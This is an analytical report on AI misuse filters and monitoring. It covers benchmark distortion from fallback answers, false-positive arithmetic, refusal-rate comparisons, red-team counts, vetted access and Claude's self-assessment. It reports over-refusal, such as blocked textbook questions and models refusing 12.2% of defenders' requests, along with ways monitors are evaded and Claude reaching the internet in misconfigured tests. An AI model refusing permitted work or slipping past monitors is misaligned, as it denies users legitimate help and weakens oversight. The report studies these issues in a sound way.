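Artificial Analysis and Vals AI handled fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, counted the answers from Opus as Fable's own. About 8% of tasks had fallen back to Opus, and the blended result still took first place. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with fallback answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second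 place to 94th.

Opus 4.8 accounts for the difference between those two scores, having supplied 37.62 of the 93.18 points, or about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. The higher score reflects what a user of the apps would get and the lower one what a developer would get without fallback, but neither measures Fable 5's knowledge of science.

Another option is to leave out the affected tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus. Dropping tasks can skew a model's score if they are unusually hard. That probably had little effect here, since the rival GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% without the diverted tasks and 24.0% on the full test.

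ARC Prize, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified test because Anthropic's new data retention rules would have exposed its secret questions.

Anthropic's own comparisons have the same problem. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and the nominally weaker Opus 5 scored 26.9%, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero wherever a safeguard intervened. Part of Fable 5.1's jump to 31.4% may therefore come from fewer safeguard interventions rather than a better model. The closest thing to a direct measure of how much the filters lower scores comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test on which Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of that five-point gap could be chance.

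### Whether the broad filter was justified

Anthropic's main argument is that narrowing the biology filter took weeks of rewriting and retraining, and that holding the model back until that work was done would have delayed everyone by weeks or months. Programmers and accountants gained access in June without leaving biologists worse off, since biologists would not have had the model either way. This is a good argument for launching with a crude filter if the company then improves it. The August update is evidence that Anthropic did, at least for everyday questions.

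Anthropic also argues that a narrow filter is no longer enough. Its older classifiers blocked a small set of questions about biological weapons, but a capable group can disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research, and the model is now good enough at research for this to matter. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams led by generalists outperformed all three led by specialists. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but if the result holds up, the model can substitute for scarce expertise, which is what Anthropic fears most.

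The case is weaker where it rests on the threat from hostile states. Anthropic cites American intelligence assessments that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programs. But it concedes in its own safety document that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of obtaining the model without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. A filter on the public product would not stop such a theft. It matters more for smaller groups that have some skill but cannot break into Anthropic.

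Critics object that the filter blocked questions with no plausible connection to a weapon. School textbooks answer "What is protein?", so letting that question through would do no harm, and no ratio of harms could justify blocking it. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch." Anthropic never disputed this, and its launch announcement described them as stricter than ideal. The defense has to be that the classifier couldn't yet reliably tell such questions from dangerous ones. That defense depends on the state of the technology in June and gets weaker every month.

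A more serious objection is that Anthropic keeps full use of a model it restricts for others. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people researching cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose the model's help, and argued that concentrating such abilities slows science. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, made a similar point about AI research, where Anthropic could use its best model while hindering others. Anthropic's biologists did use its best model, and the company reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its in-house drug design about tenfold. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic presented further results from Mythos and Opus models and noted that its most capable model still blocked such research for others.

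Anthropic answers that vetted outsiders will get access too. The strength of this answer depends on how many people get access and how soon. In biology, the first participants enrolled only around the end of the summer.

### Vetted access

Vetting helps because the developer often can't tell a request's purpose from its text. The toxicology student's question about hospital tests was over the 0.1% threshold because perhaps one asker in 200, or 0.5%, means harm. If checks on identity and employer reduce that to one in 20,000, or 0.005%, the same question is well under the threshold, and the developer can answer it without changing how it weighs the harms.

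Anthropic was already making exceptions before Fable 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists who could use its models without the real-time filters for chemical and biological weapons:

- employees of one major life sciences company, with up to 10,000 exemptions
- users of Claude Gov, a version for US government networks that require a Secret or Top Secret clearance, with no fixed limit on numbers
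- a few hundred other users

The company vets these cases manually. It used to exempt large organizations as a whole, but since November 2025 it has instead exempted individual employees who can show a need. It also considers whether an applicant's activities could substantially increase the overall risk.

Each exemption is another way in for an attacker, who might pass the vetting or steal the key that a vetted customer's software uses to log in. If each of 10,000 exempt users had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one compromise would be about 10%. If each user's chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be about 63%. Anthropic monitors how exempt accounts are used and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. It considers this kind of attack unlikely but "not implausible," and expects to grant more exemptions over time.

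Anthropic started more cautiously with its programs for Mythos-class models. In June it planned to give a small number of biologists Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. In September it announced the Life Sciences Verification Program alongside Fable 5.1. This program instead offers Mythos 5.1 with some safeguards adapted to professional research and all others left in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had already enrolled the first participants. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organizations, so a vaccine researcher in Nairobi could not have used it, whatever her credentials. Anthropic has since said the program also covers Opus and Sonnet models, which may let in people who don't need the strongest model.

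A parallel Cyber Verification Program gives defenders certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and in September the company planned to add Mythos models. For users without this access, Fable 5.1 still passes to another model requests for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), exploit writing, and scans of compiled programs for flaws.

OpenAI's access tiers for GPT-6 Astra depend partly on scale, since only vetted users can run large automated searches for software flaws. A volunteer who maintains one small program may never notice that limit. A security firm that scans thousands of programs would have to apply, but such firms are among the applicants who can most easily prove their identity. Vetting works worst for people who have a legitimate need but no institution behind them, such as an independent security researcher or a student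 with a question about toxicology.

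## What false-positive and false-negative rates mean in deployment

In this invented example, an assistant handles 100 million exchanges a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful exchanges and 99,999,000 harmless ones. A filter catches 94% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a day it produces

1,000 × 0.94 = 940 correct flags

99,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000 false flags

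Precision is 940 / 1,000,930, or about 0.09%, even though the filter is right about 99% of all exchanges.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.05% and the detection rate stays the same, the filter still produces about 50,000 false flags, and precision rises to about 1.8% (940 of 50,940 flags). For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 106,000 harmless exchanges.

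The simplest way to cut false positives is to raise the threshold, which would probably also lower the detection rate. But when harm is this rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If the detection rate dropped to 60% while the false-positive rate fell to 0.05%, precision would still be about 1.2%, roughly 13 times the starting figure.

The 94% and 1% figures come from a real system, Claude's assessments of its own conversations, as reported in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). They apply to the cases that most needed attention. Detection was 78% across all potentially harmful conversations. The assessments don't block anything, so a false flag harms the user much less than a wrongful block would.

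A filter with low precision can still be worth having. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the hypothetical filter stops about 1,064 harmless exchanges for every harmful one it catches. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop, using this filter is slightly worse than having none. At a rate of 0.05%, it stops about 53 harmless exchanges per catch and is easily worthwhile on the same assumption. These figures are averages, though, so stopping the exchanges that score just above the threshold may still not be worthwhile.

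### When harm is more common

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flag is correct = (harmful / harmless exchanges) × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

If a scanner flags 94% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by 94. When one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a flag raises those odds from 1:99,999 to about 1:1,064, so the scanner flags about 1,064 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

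Conversations about suicide have a much higher base rate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have "conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." With 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI released the estimate alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) was still using it the following August.

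The table compares three base rates. The middle one is the share of prompts about self-harm that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic in 2022. All the precision figures assume 94% detection.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 exchanges (invented) | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| 0.04% of prompts | 3.6% | 43% |
| 0.15% of users per week | 12% | 74% |

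At 100 million prompts a day and a 1% false-positive rate, the filter in the middle row would still raise about a million false flags a day. Its precision is higher because it would also raise 37,600 correct flags instead of 940.

The last row shows numbers of people and assumes the filter classifies each person once a week. If it classified every exchange instead, and its errors were independent, someone with 50 harmless exchanges in a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% false-positive rate.

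The precision a filter needs also depends on what happens after a flag. If a suicide filter's flag only makes the assistant add a crisis line number, most people flagged by mistake lose little. Precision of 12% might be good enough for that, but it would be a poor basis for anything more intrusive.

Base rates this low are themselves hard to measure, because whatever detects the cases also makes mistakes. As an illustration with invented error rates, take a detector that catches 94% of the people at risk, wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, and flags 0.15% of users in total. The true share is then

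(0.15% − 0.1%) / (94% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.053%

or about a third of the raw figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the true share would be 0.149%, so the raw figure would be almost exactly right. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that OpenAI called its numbers rough and said the categories overlap. For that reason, nobody should add the 0.15% to the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania.

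### Four rates that are easy to confuse

The hypothetical assistant from earlier now uses the better filter, which wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Every flag leads to a stop, and each session contains ten exchanges.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged / all harmless exchanges | 0.05% |
| Refusal rate on production traffic | All exchanges stopped / all exchanges | 0.051% |
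| Share of sessions affected | Sessions with at least one stop / all sessions | Up to 0.51% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | Harmless exchanges flagged / all exchanges flagged | 98.2% |

All four figures describe the same filter on the same day, but a developer who wanted to make it look good would cite the first, and a critic would cite the last.

The refusal rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate here because so few of the stops are correct. A system that stops 0.05% of all traffic can't be wrongly stopping much more than 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But the refusal rate doesn't measure misses. A filter that is switched off has a refusal rate of zero and misses every harmful exchange. The refusal rate is also a less accurate guide to the false-positive rate where harm is more common. In the self-harm example from 2022, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would flag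 about 0.088% of prompts, and 43% of those flags would be correct.

The share of sessions affected depends on how stops cluster. If each of the day's 50,940 stops falls in a different session, they affect 0.51% of sessions. If a typical affected session has five stops, the share is 0.1%. Clustering also affects how to read Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, which was measured in sessions.

### Anthropic's published refusal rates

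Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025. Their rate is 87% lower, but the two figures measure rather different things.

The older figure is the increase in the refusal rate when classifiers are added. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users, Sharma and colleagues found that the system refused 0.38 percentage points more with classifiers than without, or about 19 more conversations. A count of 19 has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 30, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

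The newer figure is the share of queries that the classifiers would have stopped in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If conversations averaged five queries and each stop fell in a different conversation, stopping 0.05% of queries would affect 0.25% of conversations. That is within the range for the older figure, assuming Sharma and colleagues counted a conversation as refused if any part of it was refused. A difference in units could therefore explain much of the apparent improvement.

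The difference in subject matter, by contrast, makes the 2026 system's 0.05% look even better than it does in the paper. The 0.38% comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 system also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Sharma and colleagues also built an improved version for that wider range, and its false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

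The most useful baseline is in the 2026 paper's own comparison of four systems, which includes a version of the older design.

| | Weapons covered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, main test | Chemical | 0.38% (added) |
| Sharma and colleagues, wider version | All four kinds | About 1.74% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, separate input and output classifiers | All four kinds | 0.073% |
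| Cunningham and colleagues, one exchange classifier | All four kinds | 0.038% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, small classifier, then a larger one | All four kinds | 0.036% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe, then a larger classifier | All four kinds | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than 0.073%, but about a third higher than those of the two intermediate systems. On the invented assistant, going from 0.036% to 0.050% would add 14,000 stops a day. This looks like a reasonable trade for a system that uses an eighth of the computing, and Cunningham and colleagues claim only the best balance of refusals, computing and resistance to attack. The final design improved on the one before it mainly by using less computing, but "0.05%, down from 0.38%" suggests that it improved by refusing less.

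These figures don't measure how many of the stops were correct. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a perfect filter would refuse 0.001% of traffic, so nearly all of the 0.05% would be mistakes. Outsiders don't know the real base rate for weapons of mass destruction, but it seems unlikely to be high enough to change that conclusion.

### Why misses are harder to measure

False positives are fairly simple to estimate. Reviewers can read 1,000 of the day's flags, find that about 982 are wrong, and apply that proportion to all of the day's flags. To estimate false negatives, they would have to search the traffic that the filter didn't flag.

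In the example, the better filter misses 60 harmful exchanges a day among almost 100 million unflagged ones, or about one in 1.7 million. At 30 seconds per exchange, a reviewer reading a random sample would need about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work, to find one miss on average. Reviewers would learn very little from smaller samples. Finding nothing harmful in 100,000 unflagged exchanges would be weak evidence that the filter works, because even with no filter, a sample of that size would contain nothing harmful about 37% of the time.

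Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judged one in 10,000 harmless exchanges to be harmful, they would wrongly report about 167 scanner misses for every real one.

A reviewer who reads only a single exchange will also overlook some false negatives. OpenAI says that signs of risk to users or others can be subtle, spread over several messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. A reviewer who judged each message separately would then label them all harmless and count no false negative, even though the conversation as a whole should have been flagged.

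One approach that takes less work is to compare the filter with a better one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues did this with self-assessment, so their 94% is the share of a stronger classifier's high-priority flags that self-assessment also raised. It doesn't count cases that both missed. If the stronger classifier found 80 of every 100 high-priority cases, self-assessment would have found about 75 of those 80 (0.94 × 80). It might also have caught some of the other 20, so its true detection rate would be between about 75% and 95%. The lower end is perhaps more likely, because language models tend to have trouble with similar cases.

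Outsiders can't do this because they don't see the traffic, but they can create test accounts. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes a study by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children. The group set up more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all.

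Testing a dozen accounts can be enough to reveal a serious fault. If a system sent a timely alert 80% of the time, it would fail on five accounts in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, but OpenAI's objection implies that they had a common cause. OpenAI says that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent's account is linked, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. If so, the activation delay explains only part of the result.

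Developers mostly find false negatives, or misses, by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system. Every successful attack is a miss, so developers don't have to search for misses in ordinary traffic. Attackers who can adjust their prompts to a filter's reactions succeed more often than any fixed set of test prompts suggests.

A failure rate from red-teaming isn't a false-negative rate. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.005 failures per thousand attempts, but they count only attacks that drew dangerous answers to most of the test questions. Many of the other attempts are early drafts of an attack or succeed on only one or two questions. Using that figure in the precision formula would imply a detection rate of 99.9995%, which nobody claims.

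### How certain the red-team counts are

The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested had 13, 2, 5 and 1 high-risk failures. With counts this small, luck matters a lot.

If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

A 95% interval includes every λ that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. For a single failure, the upper limit is the λ at which one failure or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

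e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 5.57

The lower limit is the λ at which one failure or more would have a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 0.025

Dividing by the 198,000 attempts gives an interval of 0.0001 to 0.028 failures per thousand. The same method works for the other systems.

| | Failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
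| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap from 0.010 to 0.028, so a true rate of 0.02, for instance, is compatible with both results.

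A direct comparison can sometimes find a difference between two rates even when their intervals overlap, but it finds none here. If the two systems failed equally often, the newest would have one failure or none about 15% of the time, allowing for chance in both systems' counts. At its observed failure rate, the newest system would have needed about 1.6 million attempts, eight times as many, for the two intervals to separate.

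These intervals understate the uncertainty. One participant may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the attempts are far from independent. Someone who automates an attack can also add many hopeless attempts, which lowers the failure rate without making the filter stronger. The tests also used different assistants, and the questions and rewards changed along the way. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless give the rates to five decimal places in their comparison, with no intervals.

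More attempts would help, and automation could supply them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists as completed in October 2026 the goal of developing an internal way to find jailbreaks that is at least as good as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic judged this itself, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. Attacks from one automated system probably resemble each other more than those from hundreds of people, so a million automated attempts would provide less information than a million independent ones.

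### Who gets the false positives

Benchmarks of excessive refusal test models on the kinds of harmless request they refuse most often. XSTest (2023) has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that are harmful. OR-Bench (2024) has 80,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, written by language models.

Newer tests put more weight on specialist knowledge. Scale AI's *Fortress*, released in 2025, has more than 1,010 prompts written by experts on weapons, political violence, and criminal and financial activities. Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one. A model gets one score for how much harmful content it produces and another for how often it refuses the harmless prompts. The pairing is useful because a model can't do well on both scores just by being more or less strict. The public ranking is less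 useful because it sorts models by the first score and puts the second in parentheses, so a model that refused everything would come first.

Over-refusal benchmarks such as OR-Bench don't measure the false-positive rate on real traffic. They use prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them, so a model that refuses 5% of OR-Bench might refuse almost no ordinary requests. These benchmarks are better for comparing models and finding particular weaknesses.

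*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examines 2,390 real interactions between AI models and defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the defenders' requests outright, and the refusal rate varied widely between tasks.

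| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Vocabulary seems to explain much of the difference in refusal rates between tasks. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words like "exploit" or "payload," and log analysis rarely needs such words. Oddly, hardening, the most purely defensive task on the list, has the highest rate.

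Students who said they were authorized were refused more often. When the researchers removed such statements from the prompts, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell thinks models treat a claim of authorization as confirmation that the task is dangerous, and regards this as a failure. It may be partly rational, though. If 60% of attackers claim to be authorized and only 20% of defenders do (both numbers are invented), a claim triples the odds that the person is an attacker. Either way, Campbell's remedy makes sense, which is for the system to learn about authorization from something harder to fake than the text of a prompt. Vetted access programs try to do this.

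This study is limited evidence about filters because it counts all refusals by the assistant, many of which probably came from the models' own training. The users were also students under time pressure, whose wording may differ from professionals'. Still, an average could easily hide the refusals of a small group like this. If defenders sent 0.1% of all requests and had 12.2% of them refused, those refusals would add only 0.012 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

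The evidence on dialect is older and concerns hate speech. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) showed that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they came from people who identified themselves as African American. The human labels in the training data had the same bias, so reproducing those labels more accurately would not have removed it. Classifiers trained on examples written by language models could inherit a similar bias from the models, but the refusal rates Anthropic has published for its classifiers would not reveal it because they are single averages.

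The better-known gap between languages is in misses. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that the models of the time were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in widely used ones. That result concerns models' trained refusals rather than filters, and today's models are much better at languages. Results for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard suggest that filters can have similar trouble, since its smallest model lost about ten points on prompts in many languages. But the score combines misses and false alarms, so it's unclear whether speakers of those languages would get too little protection or too many refusals.

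Even if a filter has the same error rates for every group, its flags will be correct less often in groups where fewer people are at risk. If a suicide filter detects 94% of people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 22% of its flags would be correct in an age group where 0.3% of people are at risk, but only 9% in one where 0.1% are. To equalize precision, the share of flags that are correct, the developer would need a stricter threshold for the second group, which would miss more of the people at risk in it. Unless the filter is perfect, no setting can equalize both error rates and precision while the base rates differ. Developers have to choose which to equalize, based on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm.

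### What refusal rates leave out

In November 2026 Anthropic argued that refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Refusing doesn't always reduce harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's example of suicide and self-harm: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

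In a hypothetical test of 1,000 messages from people in crisis, model A refuses to discuss any of them, while model B gives a supportive answer to 950, refuses 40 and gives a harmful answer to 10. If the test counts only refusals as successes, A scores 100% and B scores 4%. If it counts both refusals and harmful answers as failures, A fails 1,000 times and B fails 50 times. The second score is much closer to what a parent or a doctor would want to know, though it still treats a harmful answer as no worse than a refusal. If the test penalized harmful answers heavily enough, A would again score better than B.

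Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* likewise asks researchers applying for its grants to count excessive refusal as a failure alongside harm. For biology and cybersecurity, the company now recommends that models help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details. That advice applies mainly to the assistant's training and to what the user receives after the filter stops an exchange, not to the filter itself.

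In the four-way table of harmful and harmless exchanges that all the rates above depend on, every stopped harmful exchange counts as a success, whatever the user sees next. That is nearly always right for a request about nerve gas, but if a scanner correctly flags a message about suicide and the user sees only a bare refusal, the user may be worse off than with no flag at all.

In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI measured responses more directly and reported a 65% to 80% reduction in those that fell short of the behavior it wanted in sensitive conversations. This measure is closer than a refusal rate to what Anthropic recommends. But a percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad responses remain. Drops from 20% to 5% and from 0.4% to 0.1% are both 75% reductions.

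Anthropic also recommends checking automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and testing longer conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. It follows this advice unevenly in its own classifier papers. Sharma and colleagues put error bars on their refusal rates, but the comparison in the 2026 paper has none. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out that much of this testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. An outside reader can calculate an interval from a published count, as above, but can't tell how many of a filter's stops were mistakes unless the developer labels a sample and publishes the result.

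## Checking conversations after the answer has been sent

Offline monitoring runs after the user has the answer, so it can take hours, while a real-time filter has to decide in a fraction of a second, usually from a single conversation. Offline monitoring can use a model too slow for live traffic, analyze a month of one account's conversations together, and give a human reviewer time to look at the worst cases.

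Reading conversations together helps most when none of them looks harmful alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Someone running such an app might ask an assistant, in separate conversations, for the profile of a widowed engineer, a warm reply to a stranger and a message about an unexpected hospital bill.

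Suppose each of these requests is three times as likely to come from a fraudster as from anyone else, and one account in 100,000 belongs to a fraudster. After one request, the odds of fraud are about 1 to 33,000. If ten such requests were independent pieces of evidence, they would multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the probability of fraud would be about 37%. Real requests aren't independent, though, because a novelist writing about a romance scam might make all ten.

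Attackers can also divide their work among several AI agents, so that each agent's conversation contains only a fragment of it. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* mentions one such operation, which targeted roughly 50 organizations and carried stolen credentials from one session to the next.

An account's history may be too long for a model to read at once. A business account with 1,000 conversations of 5,000 tokens each has 5 million tokens of history. For its early work on letting Claude operate a computer, Anthropic adopted hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each conversation and then summarizes the summaries. At 100 tokens per conversation summary, that history shrinks to 100,000 tokens. Summaries also expose less of the users' private text, but they can omit important details.

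Stored conversations also let a developer search for a problem nobody had thought of at the time. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic searched its stored test transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this search picked out. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding all four is only modest evidence that the scan was thorough, since a scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The same method works on users' chats.

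Flags remain unreliable even when a detector has more context. Snowflake, a data software company, built a detector that reads an AI agent's whole session, including its tool calls and their results, and tested it on internal data. According to Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt*, reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21, or 3.4%. Another 561 were authorized engineering and security work, and the rest remained uncertain. If the detector had blocked the sessions it flagged, it would have interrupted at least 561 legitimate ones.

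### Too late for the first harm

The user already has the answer by the time an offline check flags it. If a single answer is enough to cause the harm, monitoring can only help identify the person or stop a second attempt. Anthropic conceded in its May 2025 report on its weapons safeguards that its protection was lower against threats for which "relatively small amounts of guidance" from a model are enough. Offline monitoring is least useful against those threats.

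Checking conversations after the answer has been sent works much better against long projects. Suppose somebody needs 40 exchanges to build a piece of malware, and after each one the AI developer has a 10% chance of noticing and closing the account before the next. The chance of reaching the fortieth exchange is 0.9³⁹, or about 1.6%. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but a disguise that fools the monitor once will often fool it again. Someone who loses an account may also open another.

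Past flags can also make later blocking stricter. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it removes the filters after a period with few or no violations. This makes sense under the threshold rule, because a record of violations raises the probability that the next request is harmful. But it can also compound errors, since a toxicology student whom the system has wrongly flagged several times will be wrongly flagged more often.

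### Claude's self-assessment

In self-assessment, which Anthropic has used since June 2026, the assistant itself does the offline monitoring. Zhang and colleagues explain that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation." Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, the priority the conversation should have for human review, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason for the assessment.

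Recording refusals separately is useful because a refused request may still deserve investigation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors that read one message at a time and monitors that read the whole transcript so far. One of its prompts tells the monitor to judge the assistant's latest action and not the requests it received. By that standard, a man who asks twenty times for help tracking his former wife and is refused each time raises no concern, although a reviewer would want to know about him.

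Like a probe, the method needs little computing because it reuses work the assistant has already done. A language model keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for the text it has processed, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, gives Anthropic's figures as 10 extra tokens per check and less than 2% extra computing. That is plausible, since 10 tokens are 2% of a 500-token answer.

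The newspaper contrasts this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. That comparison makes self-assessment look better than it should, because the 24% matches the classifiers of early 2025. The probe-based design of January 2026 probably adds less than 1% and, unlike self-assessment, can block answers.

### What the 78%, 94% and 1% measure

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a model that follows written instructions and costs more to run. Measured against that classifier, self-assessment had a detection rate of 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, with 1% false positives.

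On the usual definition, the 1% is a share of the conversations that the stronger classifier did not flag. Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger classifier flags 1,000 out of a million conversations. Self-assessment would flag 780 of those, plus 9,990 (1%) of the other 999,000.

Some of those 9,990 may not be false. If self-assessment catches a real case that the stronger classifier misses, the comparison counts it as an error by self-assessment. On this measure, a monitor that was better than the classifier it was compared with would look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so such cases may well exist.

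All three figures measure agreement between two language models, and the 78% and 94% leave out anything both models missed. To estimate the true rates, people would have to label a sample of conversations independently of both models, including conversations that neither flagged.

Self-assessment can also flag harms that nobody listed in advance, which a constitutional classifier generally can't. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier, for example, lets phishing scams through by design. To test whether self-assessment could catch unlisted harms, researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Prothom Alo reports that Claude still detected 90% of those threats. Claude had no doubt read a lot about fraud in its general training, so the result is weaker evidence about harms that are new to everyone.

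According to the same newspaper, self-assessment detected more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse in August 2026 that were linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. This is strong evidence that the method finds serious misuse. But because the check runs after the answer has been sent, it could not block any of these exchanges, though Claude may have refused many of the requests.

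### The assistant as its own judge

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on the same model that gave the answer. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to help, it is still present when Claude assesses the conversation. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker wasn't trying to persuade it.

This is a good objection, but how much it matters depends on how often the two failures happen together. Suppose Claude wrongly helps with 10% of harmful requests and self-assessment misses 10% of harmful conversations. If it mostly misses the conversations in which Claude wrongly helped, it will flag most refused requests but few successful attacks. The detection rate over all harmful conversations would still be 90%, even though the monitor missed most of the attacks that mattered most. Publishing separate rates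 for requests that Claude refused and requests that it answered would be more informative.

Some independence is also likely, because the second instruction gives the model a different question. A model that accepted a story about a thriller may still recognize, when asked directly, that it has just written a working method. By then it can also read its own answer, which is often plainer than the prompt. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system can miss harmful activity, especially when people deliberately try to evade it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment, for subtle misuse spread over many turns, and fixed controls that a conversation cannot override. That seems right, and Anthropic does keep its real-time classifiers.

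### Anthropic's earlier doubts

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it was putting less emphasis on offline monitoring of weapons misuse because the results weren't actionable enough. Eight months later, it described offline monitoring as an important layer of defense.

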